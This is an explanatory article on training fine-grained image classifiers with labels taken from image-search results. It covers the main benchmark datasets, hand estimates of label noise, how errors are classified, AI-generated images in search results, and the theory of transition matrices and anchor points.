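# Training on image-search results with unknown label noise: fine-grained classes and curated test sets

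## How image-search results become training labels

Image classification assigns a picture to one class on a fixed list, such as a list of bird species. It is usually done with a neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the network's answers agree with the labels on a large collection of example pictures, so somebody has to supply the labels. Almost anyone can label cats and bicycles, but few people can reliably label fine-grained classes, which are classes within one subject that look alike, such as sparrow species or successive versions of the Boeing 737.

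Image search gets around the shortage. A researcher searches for each class name, downloads the results, and labels every picture with that name without checking it. This produces a web training set in which some pictures do not show the class they are labelled with. Researchers call these errors label noise, and the share of training images with a wrong label is the noise rate. Nobody knows the noise rate of a newly downloaded set, because measuring it would take the expert labelling that the method is meant to avoid.

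Researchers test the trained network on a curated test set, a collection of pictures that people have chosen and labelled. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of test pictures for which the network ranks the correct class first. Top-5 accuracy is the share for which the correct class is among the network's first five. Random guessing among 200 bird species would give a top-1 accuracy of 0.5%.

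### Four curated sets

Builders of web training sets usually take their class list and test images from an existing curated set, so they can compare networks trained on web images with networks trained on curated ones. For fine-grained classes, four curated sets matter most.

Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) describe the bird set, usually shortened to CUB, in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. They took 200 species names from an online field guide and collected candidate pictures through the image search of Flickr, a photo-sharing site. They then filtered out bad pictures by showing each one to several crowd workers, rather than ornithologists, on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. That left 11,788 pictures, and the dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, lists 5,994 of them for training and 5,794 for testing.

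*Fine-Grained Visual Classification of Aircraft* (Maji, Rahtu and colleagues, 2013) presents FGVC-Aircraft, a set of 10,000 pictures from Airliners.net, a site where aircraft spotters post annotated photographs. About ten photographers gave permission to use their pictures, which numbered about 70,000. The team kept the 100 most common variants and chose 100 pictures of each, varying the photographer, date, airline and airport as much as possible. They split the pictures equally between training, validation (used to tune a method before the final test) and testing. A variant is the finest distinction visible from outside the aircraft, so "Boeing 737-700" covers 87 separate models. Even so, Maji and colleagues suggest that counting windows may be the best way to tell some Boeing variants apart.

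Stanford Cars falls between the two. In *3D Object Representations for Fine-Grained Categorization*, Krause, Stark and colleagues (2013) started with a car website's list of models made since 1990 and kept only visually distinct ones. They collected pictures of these from Flickr, Google and Bing. Mechanical Turk workers had to pass a deliberately hard qualifying task before judging the pictures, and the team accounted for differences in the workers' reliability. The 2013 paper describes 16,185 pictures in 197 classes, but the version in use has 196 classes, with 8,144 pictures for training and 8,041 for testing, according to *Re-rank Coarse Classification with Local Region Enhanced Features for Fine-Grained Image Recognition* (2021).

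The largest of the four comes from iNaturalist, a website where naturalists post photographs of wild plants and animals and agree on the identifications among themselves. Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2017) used these photographs to build iNaturalist 2017, which has 5,089 classes, 579,184 training pictures and 95,986 validation pictures, and described it in *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset*. They kept all of an observer's pictures of a given species in the same split, so that a network could not use a familiar camera or back garden as a clue. The best network they tried reached 67.3% top-1 and 87.5% top-5 accuracy on the validation pictures.

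### The build

Sun, Yao and colleagues (2021) built web counterparts of all four sets in *Webly Supervised Fine-Grained Recognition*. The smaller benchmark, WebFG-496, consists of Web-aircraft, Web-bird and Web-car, which cover the 100 aircraft variants, 200 bird species and 196 car models respectively.

Sun and colleagues searched Bing's images for each of the 496 class names and took the top 150 results. Discarding dead links left 71,987 of a possible 74,400 pictures. They then deleted 222 files that Pillow, a Python image library, could not open or convert to standard colour. Finally, they removed pictures that looked like copies of test pictures, which left 53,339. Each picture's label is the class name used to find it.

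| Web training set | Classes | Downloaded | Readable | Kept for training | Curated test pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web-aircraft | 100 | 14,817 | 14,772 | 13,503 | 3,333 |
| Web-bird | 200 | 29,211 | 29,098 | 18,388 | 5,794 |
| Web-car | 196 | 27,959 | 27,895 | 21,448 | 8,041 |
| WebiNat-5089 | 5,089 | 1,437,483 | 1,434,083 | 1,184,520 | 95,986 |

Image search gives researchers larger training sets without anyone having to identify the birds or planes. Web-bird has three times as many training pictures as CUB, and Web-aircraft has four times as many as FGVC-Aircraft. The classes are also nearly equal in size, with the largest bird class only 1.1 times the size of the smallest.

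Sun and colleagues chose Bing partly because the aircraft and bird test pictures came from elsewhere, which lowers the chance that a test picture turns up in training. The separation is incomplete for cars because Bing was one of the three sources of Stanford Cars. Using Bing also means that training and test pictures differ systematically in where they come from and so in how they look, which researchers call domain shift.

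WebiNat-5089, the counterpart of iNaturalist 2017, follows the same recipe, except that Sun and colleagues dropped the limit of 150 and took as many pictures per query as they could get. It has about twice as many training pictures as iNaturalist 2017, spread very unevenly across species. The moth *Udea rubigalis* has 563 pictures and the leafhopper *Hordnia atropunctata* has 4. Its labels are also much noisier, with a noise rate of about 64% in the builders' rough sample, against 27% to 35% for the three parts of WebFG-496.

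### Why wrong pictures come back

Image search relies heavily on text. Google tells website owners that it works out what an image shows from captions, image titles and the rest of the page, combined with computer vision. The file name gives only a slight clue. The most important added information is the alt text, a description that web authors attach to an image for people who cannot see it. Bing uses much the same textual signals, but its core signal is machine analysis of the picture itself, according to a Search Engine Journal article that draws on an interview with Bing's multimedia lead. Such analysis should keep teapots out of the results for a sparrow species, but it probably helped much less, at least in 2021, with keeping out other sparrows, because people were collecting the pictures to solve the problem of telling sparrows apart.

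Text-based image search relies on the words near a picture describing it, as *Semantic Image Search for Robotic Applications* (2020) points out. Often they don't. For example, a blog post about a rare oriole may also include photographs of the feeder, the garden, and a finch.

Image searches for an ambiguous class name can return pictures of the wrong thing. *Dynamically Visual Disambiguation of Keyword-based Image Search* (2019) calls this problem visual polysemy and gives the example of "coach", which can mean a bus or a sports trainer. Many FGVC-Aircraft class names are ambiguous, including Tornado (also a storm), Spitfire (a sports car) and Metroliner (an American train). The name can greatly affect how many pictures are correct. In WebVision, a web training set of mostly everyday objects, human checkers accepted 199 of 200 sampled pictures for "Tractor" but only 24 of 200 for "light,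 igniter, ignitor", according to *WebVision Database* (2017). The mix of meanings in search results also shifts over time, so the same queries would produce a different training set in another year.

Similar names and shared habitats produce subtler mistakes. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Noisy Data for Fine-Grained Recognition*, Krause, Sapp and colleagues (2015) downloaded 9.8 million Google results for 26,458 classes of birds, butterflies and moths, aircraft and dogs. They found that some pairs of classes that returned the same pictures had similar names and others had similar locations, and they discarded the shared pictures. For birds and butterflies they also searched by scientific name, which avoids most of the Tornado problem. Sun and colleagues describe neither precaution for WebFG-496.

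Later search results also tend to be less accurate than earlier ones, which is why Sun and colleagues stopped at 150 for WebFG-496. A rare species may have fewer than 150 good photographs on the web, in which case the first 150 results will include poorer matches. Krause and colleagues found that classes with more search results had somewhat fewer pictures unrelated to the subject, and they suspected this was because the engine had more pictures to choose from. WebiNat-5089 covers thousands of obscure species and sets no limit on rank, so its high noise rate is unsurprising.

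AI-generated images have since added another source of error. PetaPixel's *AI is Muddying Google Image Search Results and People Aren’t Happy* (2024) includes a screenshot of fifteen Google results for "baby peacock", of which four were real photographs. 404 Media's *Google Serves AI Generated Images of Mushrooms Putting Foragers at Risk* describes a search for *Coprinus comatus*, the shaggy ink cap, in which the first image was AI-generated and looked nothing like the mushroom. These single searches can't show how common generated images are in results, but the mushroom case suggests that searching by scientific name doesn't keep them out.

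### Two ways of sorting the errors

Researchers sort mislabeled pictures in two easily confused ways. One, used by Krause and colleagues, is by subject. Cross-domain noise consists of pictures that don't show the subject at all, such as a map of a bird's habitat or a T-shirt with the silhouette of a dog. Cross-category noise consists of pictures that show the right subject but the wrong class, such as a bird of a different species.

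Wang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Iterative Learning with Open-set Noisy Labels*, call a wrong label closed-set noise if the picture's true class is on the class list and open-set noise if it is not. In their toy example, where the only classes are jasmine and cat, a photograph of a cat labelled "jasmine" is closed-set noise and a zoo map labelled "cat" is open-set noise. They expected labelling by search query to produce open-set errors in particular. Albert, Ortego and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing out-of-distribution label noise in webly-labelled data*, make the same division but call the two kinds in-distribution and out-of-distribution noise. They sorted pictures by hand in two passes, first picking out every picture with a wrong label, then checking whether the true class of each of those was on the list.

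Suppose the query is "Hooded Oriole", one of the 200 species in CUB, and four pictures come back.

| What the picture shows | Sorted by subject | Sorted by class list |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A Hooded Oriole | correct | correct |
| A Baltimore Oriole (on the CUB list) | cross-category | closed-set |
| A Black-hooded Oriole (not on the CUB list) | cross-category | open-set |
| A map of the Hooded Oriole's range | cross-domain | open-set |

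The two vocabularies differ on the Black-hooded Oriole, an Asian bird from a different family than the Hooded Oriole. Krause and colleagues found pictures of Black-hooded Orioles labeled "Hooded Oriole" in the CUB test set, despite human checks.

Let *l* be the share of downloaded pictures that show the right subject but another class on the list, *u* the share that show the right subject but an unlisted class, and *d* the share that don't show the subject. The noise rate is *l* + *u* + *d*. Cross-category noise is *l* + *u*, cross-domain noise is *d*, closed-set noise is *l*, and open-set noise is *u* + *d*. The two pairs of terms differ only in where they place *u*. Cross-domain noise is therefore a lower bound on open-set noise, and the gap could be large, because *u* depends on how much of the subject the list leaves out. CUB names 200 species, while Krause and colleagues took 10,982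 from Wikipedia. Adding the Black-hooded Oriole to the list would change a mislabeled picture of one from open-set to closed-set noise, even though its label stays the same.

The division by class list matters because many methods for coping with label noise try to replace a suspect label with the right one from the list, and for open-set noise the list doesn't contain the right one. Albert and colleagues think this is why such methods have helped so little on web pictures. The division by subject matters because cross-domain noise may do less harm than cross-category noise. Krause and colleagues guessed that it does, because the test never includes a picture without the subject. That is a fair argument for a curated test set, but a weaker one for a phone app, whose users will also photograph things outside the subject.

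AI-generated pictures fit neither scheme neatly. A generated "baby peacock" that resembles no real chick is presumably open-set noise, but it is cross-domain only if a picture of an imaginary bird does not count as a picture of a bird.

All these errors are accidental. Pictures planted on the web to corrupt a classifier are a different problem. Experimenters sometimes add label errors deliberately so they know exactly how many there are. Wang and colleagues did this with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. For closed-set noise, they gave a chosen share of the pictures a random wrong label. For open-set noise, they kept the labels but replaced some pictures with ones from outside the ten classes. These deliberate errors are called synthetic noise, as opposed to the image-search noise found in real search results.

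### Memorisation

Given enough training, a large network can fit almost any labels, including wrong ones, but it tends to fit the wrong ones later, which makes web training sets usable. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained networks on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10, in some runs with the real data and in others with random labels or with random static in place of the pictures. In one experiment, they trained a network from scratch 100 times, each time for a single pass through the data. With real data, the network got many examples right nearly every time or wrong nearly every time. With the random versions, examples differed much less in how often the network got them right. They suggest that real pictures share patterns, which a network learns early because one adjustment helps with many pictures at once. Random labels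 have few such patterns, so the network has to fit them more or less one by one, which happens later. This late, image-by-image fitting of wrong labels is called memorisation.

When labels are noisy, test accuracy can peak during training and then fall. Albert and colleagues added synthetic noise to CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes. With 20% closed-set and 20% open-set noise, ordinary training peaked at 63.7% accuracy and finished at 55.5%. With 40% of each, it peaked at 41.4% and finished at 18.5%. Someone who has only search results cannot simply stop training at the peak, because finding it requires test pictures with trustworthy labels.

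Random errors are also easier to handle than errors that share a visual pattern. If a search for "Hooded Oriole" returns a dozen Black-hooded Orioles, they all have a black head and a yellow body, and a network might learn that pattern as early as it learns a correct one. Arpit and colleagues did not test such errors.

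## Counting the wrong images by hand

The only direct way to find out how many pictures in a web training set are wrong is to look at them. Researchers judge a random sample and assume the rest is similar. The result depends heavily on who judges and by what rule. For one dataset, the same judgements give a noise rate of 20% or 34%, depending on the rule.

### Counts by subject

Krause and colleagues counted only cross-domain noise, such as maps and T-shirts, in 1,000 pictures from each collection of Google results. Butterflies and moths had the most, at 34.2%. If a share *p* of a random sample of *n* pictures is wrong, the usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which here is about 3 percentage points. That is precise enough for the collection as a whole, but the sample is too small to estimate the rate for any single species, because the collection covers 14,553 species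 and the sample has about one picture for every 15 of them.

Anyone can spot cross-domain noise, such as a map among pictures of moths, but counting cross-category noise would have required someone who could name the species in each picture. Krause and colleagues used a classifier as a rough substitute. They trained it on CUB's training pictures, then ran it on the search results for 30 CUB species and on CUB's test pictures for the same species. For each set, they tabulated each picture's label against the species the classifier chose. Cross-category noise should appear in the table as clusters, where one species is repeatedly taken for another. Cross-domain noise should be spread thinly, because a map is an equally bad match for every species. The search results showed moderately more cross-category noise than the test pictures, with a similar pattern of confusions.

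That comparison doesn't yield a noise rate, because the classifier makes mistakes and can only predict species it was trained on. It would assign a Black-hooded Oriole to some CUB species. Using only high-confidence predictions doesn't solve the problem. When Krause and colleagues ran a dog-breed classifier on Flickr pictures, about 20% of its most confident predictions were wrong.

The Flickr images were much cleaner than Google's. They kept only Flickr pictures whose title contained the exact class name and again checked 1,000 per collection. Cross-domain noise was 1% for birds, 2.3% for butterflies and moths, and 4.5% for aircraft. They also cite a separate evaluation in which the total error rate for bird species was 16%. If the two bird figures describe similar pictures, nearly all the errors were birds of the wrong species, which an untrained judge would tend to miss.

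Sun and colleagues tried to count every kind of error. They randomly picked 100 of the 496 classes in WebFG-496 and checked 50 pictures from each, then did the same with 200 classes from WebiNat-5089. They judged 73% of the labels correct in Web-aircraft, 65% in Web-bird, 67% in Web-car and 36% in WebiNat-5089, and called these figures rough estimates.

A sample of 50 pictures gives only a rough estimate of the share of correct pictures in a class. If 65% of the sample is right, the margin of error is about 13 points either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 78%. That margin applies to what such a search returns in general. For the pictures actually in Web-bird, it is nearer 9 points, because the set has only about 92 pictures per class and the judges saw more than half of them.

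The overall figures rest on many more pictures, but the number of classes sampled matters more, because some class names return far more correct images than others, as with WebVision's "Tractor" and "lighter". A random 100 of the 496 classes would include about 20 aircraft, 40 birds and 40 cars. If the share of correct labels varies between classes with a standard deviation of 20 points, the aircraft figure is uncertain by about 8 points and the bird and car figures by about 6. The counts still establish that WebiNat-5089 is far noisier than the other three, but on that assumption they don't establish that aircraft results are cleaner than bird results.

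The 36% figure for WebiNat-5089 comes from judging 50 pictures from each class, which gives every species equal weight however many pictures it has. If species with more pictures have cleaner results, the share of correct labels among all 1.18 million pictures is higher than 36%. Some species have fewer than 50 pictures to judge.

Sun and colleagues counted the wrong images after removing the web pictures that looked most like test pictures. The removal probably made the sets noisier, because a web picture that closely resembles a correctly labelled photograph of a species is more likely than average to show that species. In Web-bird they removed 10,710 pictures, nearly twice the number of test pictures, so many of the removed pictures were probably not copies. The last column below is an upper limit, which assumes that every removed picture had the right label.

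| Web training set | Right in the sample | Share of readable pictures removed | Right before removal, at most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web-aircraft | 73% | 9% | 75% |
| Web-bird | 65% | 37% | 78% |
| Web-car | 67% | 23% | 75% |
| WebiNat-5089 | 36% | 17% | 47% |

So the bird searches may have been no worse than the aircraft searches. A new download should have a somewhat lower noise rate than Sun and colleagues' percentages, unless it is filtered in the same way.

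### Sorting the errors in mini-WebVision

None of these counts separates closed-set from open-set noise. Albert and colleagues separated the two for mini-WebVision, the first 50 classes of WebVision, which are all fish, birds, amphibians and reptiles. They drew three random samples of 2,000 pictures and sorted the pictures by hand. The counts in each sample add up to 1,999.

| Sample | Right | Open-set noise | Closed-set noise |
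| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,441 (72.1%) | 460 (23.0%) | 98 (4.9%) |
| 2 | 1,440 (72.0%) | 429 (21.5%) | 130 (6.5%) |
| 3 | 1,335 (66.8%) | 573 (28.7%) | 91 (4.6%) |
| Average | 70.3% | 24.4% | 5.3% |

Open-set noise makes up four fifths of the errors in every sample, give or take a few percentage points. This supports the suspicion that most wrong images in search results belong to none of the listed classes.

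But the samples differ more than they should. With 2,000 pictures the margin of error is about 2 points, and sample 3 is more than 5 points below the other two. A chi-square test gives a value of about 17.8 with two degrees of freedom, and random draws from one set, judged the same way, would differ that much about once in 7,000 tries. Something else must have changed between samples. Perhaps a different person judged sample 3, the same person became stricter, or the draw wasn't fully random. Albert and colleagues don't say who judged the pictures.

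The more realistic margin of error for the average is about 7.5 points, calculated from the spread between the three samples. Pooling all 6,000 pictures gives a margin of about 1 point, but that leaves out whatever changed between samples.

The split between the two kinds of noise also depends on how much of the subject the class list covers, and this one covers only 50 animals. Albert and colleagues mention, as a contrast, Clothing1M, a set of pictures from shopping websites sorted into 14 types of clothing. Its closed-set noise is very high because a mislabelled picture usually shows another garment on the list. Fine-grained web sets probably fall somewhere between the two.

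### One dataset, several noise rates

The largest hand count is in *WebVision Database*. The team took 200 pictures from each of WebVision's 1,000 classes and asked three Mechanical Turk workers whether each label was right. With 200,000 pictures, the sampling error is only about 0.2 percentage points, but the noise rate is still uncertain because the workers often disagreed. About 66% of the pictures got two or three votes in favour, about 14% got one, and about 20% got none.

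The estimated noise rate is 20% if a label counts as wrong only when all three workers reject it, and 34% if a majority is enough. Over the training set of 2.4 million pictures, that is a difference of about 340,000 labels. WebVision used the majority rule to choose its test pictures. *Beyond Synthetic Noise* (2019), a benchmark with known noise rates, was stricter still and kept labels only where at least three annotators agreed unanimously.

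The lower figure is the one that later papers repeat. A survey, *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024), gives WebVision's noise rate as about 20%. *Confidence Adaptive Regularization for Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Lu, Bo and He, 2021) gives about 20% for mini-WebVision, but cites the paper on the full dataset. Mini-WebVision has only 50 of WebVision's 1,000 classes and uses only the Google results, while more than half of WebVision comes from Flickr. Albert and colleagues looked at mini-WebVision itself and found about 30% of the images wrong.

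In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues list WebVision's noise rate as not available, but in the same table they accept an estimate of 38% for Clothing1M because researchers had verified the labels of a subset. By that standard, crowd workers' votes on WebVision images might also have been enough for an estimate. Leaving the rate out is still reasonable, since most of WebVision's images have no verified label and crowd workers' votes are weak verification for fine-grained classes such as salamanders.

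### What goes wrong for birds, aircraft and cars

A judge can catch a map or a T-shirt much more easily than a bird of the wrong species. A species name covers males, females, young birds and every season's plumage, which may look less alike than two different species do. The text that comes with a picture doesn't always specify which of these it shows. WebVision includes a Google picture described as a male brambling, a finch of northern Europe and Asia, but the text with a Flickr picture of the same species gives only the name, the place and a date in October. A male brambling has a black head in spring and a much duller one in autumn, so a judge who compares the October bird with a spring male could easily reject a correct label. The judge might also accept a female chaffinch, a close relative, as a brambling.

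Insects are also difficult because a search for a moth may return its caterpillar. Whether that counts as a picture of the species depends on the definition. If the test set has only adult moths, a caterpillar does not help training even though its label is correct.

For aircraft, the errors that are hard to spot are confusions between variants of one type. Some Boeing variants differ in their number of windows, which can't be counted in a picture taken from the front. Whether cabin photographs and scale models count as errors depends on the definition of noise. A photograph of the seats in a Boeing 737-700 has a correct label but shows nothing a classifier could use, while a good scale model has the right shape but isn't an aircraft. No published count seems to list either separately. Such images may partly explain why Krause and colleagues found more cross-domain noise for aircraft than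 for birds on Flickr, since people label pictures of cockpits and cabins with the name of the aircraft.

Car classes combine a model with a year, so Stanford Cars lists the Dodge Caliber Wagon twice, for 2007 and 2012. A picture of the 2007 car under the 2012 label is closed-set noise. A picture of a 2009 Caliber is harder to place because its year matches neither class, but it could look like a car from one of them. Depending on how the judge treats it, the label is correct, closed-set noise or open-set noise. The year may matter a great deal when a manufacturer restyles a car partway through its production run, but it makes no visible difference in other years. Car dealers' pages are another likely source of errors because each shows many cars and names many models, but there seems to be no separate count of these errors either.

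### Why counting needs experts

Krause and colleagues measured how well non-experts judge look-alike classes. They gave raters dog pictures that a classifier had mislabeled and asked whether each showed a particular breed. With a standard form that gave the breed's name, a description and a link to an image search, the raters were wrong 28.5% of the time. A form with example pictures of the breed and those most often confused with it reduced the error rate to 23.8% and the time per picture from 4.1 seconds to 1.68.

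Mistakes like these bias a count, and a larger sample doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a share *a* of the labels is right, and judges are wrong about a share *e* of both the correctly and the incorrectly labelled pictures. They will then accept a share *m* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*, which is closer to 50% than *a* is. Solving for the true share gives *a* = (*m* − *e*)/(1 − 2*e*). If the judges of Web-bird were wrong 10% of the time, the measured 65% would mean a true share of 69%, and if they were wrong 20% of the time, 75%. For WebiNat-5089, the same error rates would lower the measured 36% to 33% or 27%.

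Real judges are unlikely to be equally prone to accepting wrong images and rejecting correct ones. Someone who has never heard of the Black-hooded Oriole will tend to accept a photograph of one as a Hooded Oriole, and will rarely reject a clear photograph of a real Hooded Oriole. These errors make a web training set look cleaner than it is. Without knowing who judged the bird and insect pictures, nobody can say whether Sun and colleagues' figures are too high or too low.

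Experts are better, but they don't always agree. Austen, Bindemann and colleagues (2018), in *Species identification by conservation practitioners using online images*, asked licensed UK great crested newt surveyors to sort online pictures of native and non-native newts by species. All of them identified the native species, but overall agreement was low. More experienced surveyors were no more accurate, and some were reluctant to name a species at all. People counting wrong search results usually have to mark each label right or wrong, even when they are unsure.

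In *Crowdsourcing snake identification with online communities*, a larger crowd of 250 participants from groups of professional herpetologists and keen amateurs named the snakes in 963 photographs. A majority of participants gave the right species for only 35% of the photographs. However, the most common answer was an incorrect identification for just 16%, so pooling many answers helps a good deal.

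A crowd can also agree on the wrong answer. Of the 79 people who identified one photograph of a Mojave rattlesnake (*Crotalus scutulatus*), 57 called it a western rattlesnake (*Crotalus oreganus*) and 9 were right. If three people drawn at random from such a group took a majority vote, the method used for WebVision, they would choose the western rattlesnake about four times in five. This kind of error is most likely among look-alike species, so a noise rate based on three-person votes is least reliable for fine-grained classes.

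### AI-generated pictures

Most of these counts date from before image generators became common. More recent web collections are very large, and their builders rely on the search engine for quality. *Using Knowledge Graphs to harvest datasets for efficient CLIP model training* (2025) gathered about 33 million pictures from 416,000 queries for around $10,000 in search fees, and relied on the engines to match pictures to text. In its early tests on living things, Bing's results were of much higher quality than Google's, so a count made on one engine, such as Krause and colleagues' on Google, may not apply to another.

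Nobody seems to have published a measurement of the share of AI-generated pictures in Google or Bing image results. The nearest count comes from social media. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) annotated the top 30 search results on TikTok and Instagram in Spain, Germany and Poland. AI-generated imagery appeared in about 25% of the TikTok results and about 4.9% of the Instagram results, and more than 80% of it was photorealistic. Those platforms reward posts that attract attention, so the figures are a poor guide to image searches for an insect such as a leafhopper. The fivefold gap between the two platforms suggests that a rate measured on one source can't be assumed to hold for another.

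These pictures are also hard to count by eye. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) ran an online test with 120 pictures that were difficult partly because the generated ones were carefully chosen. The 165 participants correctly told real from generated 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, and repeated attempts improved their scores only a little. By the formula above, judges that inaccurate would report a share of generated pictures close to 50% almost regardless of the true share.

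Knowing the subject helps people spot some fakes. The ornithological writer Menzie (2026), in *AI生成画像は野鳥観察を変えてしまうのか？*, a Japanese translation of a 2024 *British Birds* article, describes a picture of a "baby peacock" that circulated on social media, a tiny bird on someone's palm with big eyes and glossy blue feathers all over. People who knew a little about birds could see at once that it was fake, while others left thousands of admiring comments. But Menzie also had an AI system turn a photograph of a common sandpiper into a realistic wader with a crest. To recognise that image as fake, a judge would need to know that no such species exists.

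Photographs retouched with AI may be the hardest to check by hand. *“国家级新纪录”，竟是AI修出来的鸟图* (2026), an article from the Chinese popular-science outlet 果壳, describes a supposed first national record of a bird that turned out to be a photograph altered with AI. The bird and setting in such a picture are real, but the software may have changed the details that identify the species, so it doesn't help much to ask whether the picture is AI-generated or to ask an expert what species it shows.

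### Pictures with several objects

All the counts so far assume one label per picture. Many photographs show more than one thing, such as two species at a feeder, so a single label can be right but incomplete. In *Webly Supervised Multi-Label Recognition*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (July 2026) measured the extent of this problem for everyday objects. They searched Google, Baidu and Bing for combinations of 80 object names, such as "person, car, bus", and labelled each picture with all the names in its query. The resulting dataset, Web-COCO, has 290,000 pictures, of which they annotated 20,000 by hand.

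When a picture can have several labels, a single noise rate can't separate wrong labels from missing ones. Precision is the share of assigned labels that are right, such as the share of pictures labelled "vase" that contain a vase. Recall is the share of objects present that are labelled, such as the share of pictures containing a vase that have "vase" among their labels. Averaged over the 80 object types, precision was 46.1% and recall was 64.6%.

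This is much worse than the 65% to 73% for birds, cars and aircraft, even though objects such as vases are easy to recognise. The likely reason is that a search engine that finds no good match for "chair, dining table, vase" can return a picture with only a chair and a table, which makes the vase label wrong. Labels are missing when a picture contains something that wasn't in the query, such as a cup on the table. The averages also give each type of object equal weight, although "person" alone accounts for about 15% of the labels and the 20 rarest types together for about 5%. A few rare objects with very poor results could therefore lower the averages a lot.

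## What theory says about an unknown noise rate

Counting errors by hand is slow and imprecise, but the noise rate generally cannot be worked out from the web labels alone, even with unlimited pictures, without assuming something about the classes or the errors. How the errors are distributed matters more than the rate, so plain training can succeed at a high noise rate and fail at a low one.

### The transition matrix

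The standard model treats a label as the true class with random errors added. In a group of pictures so alike that no classifier could tell them apart, let *p*ᵢ be the share that truly show class *i*, and let *T*ᵢⱼ be the probability that a picture of class *i* gets label *j*. The share of the group with label *j* is *q*ⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ. The values *T*ᵢⱼ form the transition matrix, which has a row for each true class and a column for each label. Its diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label, so the group's noise rate is 1 − Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*T*ᵢᵢ.

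Suppose there are two species, A and B. Pictures of A get label A 80% of the time, and pictures of B get label B 70% of the time. In a group where 80% of the pictures show A, 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 70% of the pictures have label A, and 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 22% of the labels are wrong.

*Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) sorts noise models by what the errors depend on. In symmetric noise, every picture has the same chance of a wrong label, and all wrong labels are equally likely. With 200 species and a 30% noise rate, a Hooded Oriole would get each of the other 199 names about 0.15% of the time. In class-dependent noise, each class has its own row in a matrix of label probabilities. Hooded Orioles can be labeled "Baltimore Oriole" far more often than "Brown Pelican", but the probabilities are the same for every Hooded Oriole picture. In image-dependent noise, the matrix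 changes from picture to picture. A spring male brambling might get the right label 90% of the time and an autumn one 60%. Image-search noise is almost certainly image-dependent, but most methods for estimating the matrix assume class-dependent noise.

Hand counts give the share of pictures labelled A that show A, whereas the transition matrix contains the share of pictures showing A that are labelled A. Suppose a search for A returns 90 pictures of A and 10 of B, and a search for B returns 60 of B and 40 of A. The results for A look cleaner, at 90% right against 60%, but only 69% of the 130 pictures of A have the right label, compared with 86% of the 70 pictures of B. Converting one figure into the other requires the true number of pictures in each class, as the formulas in Zhang, Tian and Li (2026), *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood*, show.

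### Why the labels don't reveal the rate

Suppose a group of near-identical pictures has label A 70% of the time and label B 30%. All four rows below fit those percentages exactly. The first and third come from an example in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* (Liu, Cheng and Zhang, 2022).

| Pictures that show A | A pictures labelled B | B pictures labelled A | Noise rate | Best possible accuracy |
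| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 30% | (no B pictures) | 30% | 100% |
| 80% | 20% | 30% | 22% | 80% |
| 70% | 10% | 23.3% | 14% | 70% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 70% |

The first row describes one clear class with 30% wrong labels, and the last describes two species that photographs can't separate, with no wrong labels. A million more pictures would pin down the 70% more precisely but wouldn't show which row is correct. A noise rate of 70% would also fit the data if every picture shows B, though researchers usually rule that out by assuming that labels are right more often than not.

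The best answer for these pictures is A in all four rows, so a network can still learn it despite the ambiguity. But the ambiguity makes accuracy harder to interpret. A classifier that scores 70% on such pictures against true labels may be as good as any classifier could be, or it may be getting 30% of an easy class wrong.

Even when label noise depends only on the class, the full collection of images and labels doesn't determine the noise rate, as Zhang and colleagues show algebraically. Suppose a search for species A returns 80% A and 20% B, and a search for species B returns 80% B and 20% A. Alternatively, suppose B is so variable that a fifth of its individuals look just like A. Then the search for B may have returned only B, and the search for A 75% A and 25% B. The pictures and labels are unchanged, but the average noise rate across the two searches falls from 20% to 12.5%. Choosing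 between the two accounts requires knowing what species B looks like.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) proves a similar result for two classes. With one label per picture, a continuum of noise processes produces the same data, so the data can't generally show whether a classifier's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

### Anchor points

The usual escape is to assume that each class has some anchor points, pictures that are certain to belong to it. If a picture certainly shows A, the only errors in its labels come from row A of the matrix, so the label shares for pictures like it are that row. In practice the method has three steps:

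1. Train a network on the noisy labels to estimate the label probabilities for each picture.
2. For each class, find the picture with the highest probability of that label and treat it as an anchor point.
3. Read off its label probabilities as the row for that class.

Given the matrix, one can solve *q*ⱼ = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ*T*ᵢⱼ for the true class probabilities. If the anchor points show that A pictures get label A 80% of the time and B pictures get label B 70% of the time, the 70:30 group must be 80% A, as in the second row of the table.

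This assumption can fail for classes that look alike. If two model years of a car have identical bodywork, no exterior photograph is certain to show one year rather than the other, so neither class has an anchor point. If the clearest photographs of the first year have an 80% chance of showing that year and a 20% chance of showing the other, the method will report a 20% noise rate even when every label is correct, because it counts the ambiguity as label noise.

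Image-dependent noise can instead make the estimate too low, because the anchor points are the easiest pictures in a class, which probably have the fewest wrong labels. Anchor points for bramblings would be spring males, so the method would estimate 10% noise for the species and miss the 40% among autumn birds. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Tackling Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Dynamic Distribution Calibration*, use a model in which the noise rate near the boundary between two classes can take any value. They also warn that the assumptions behind estimating an image-dependent matrix, including anchor points, are hard or even impossible to check.

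Small mistakes in the matrix can matter when classes are close. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) has an example with five classes in which the true matrix gives a picture a 30% probability of being in class 4 and 28% of being in class 2. Changing two entries, by about 2% of the matrix's total size, makes class 3 the most likely.

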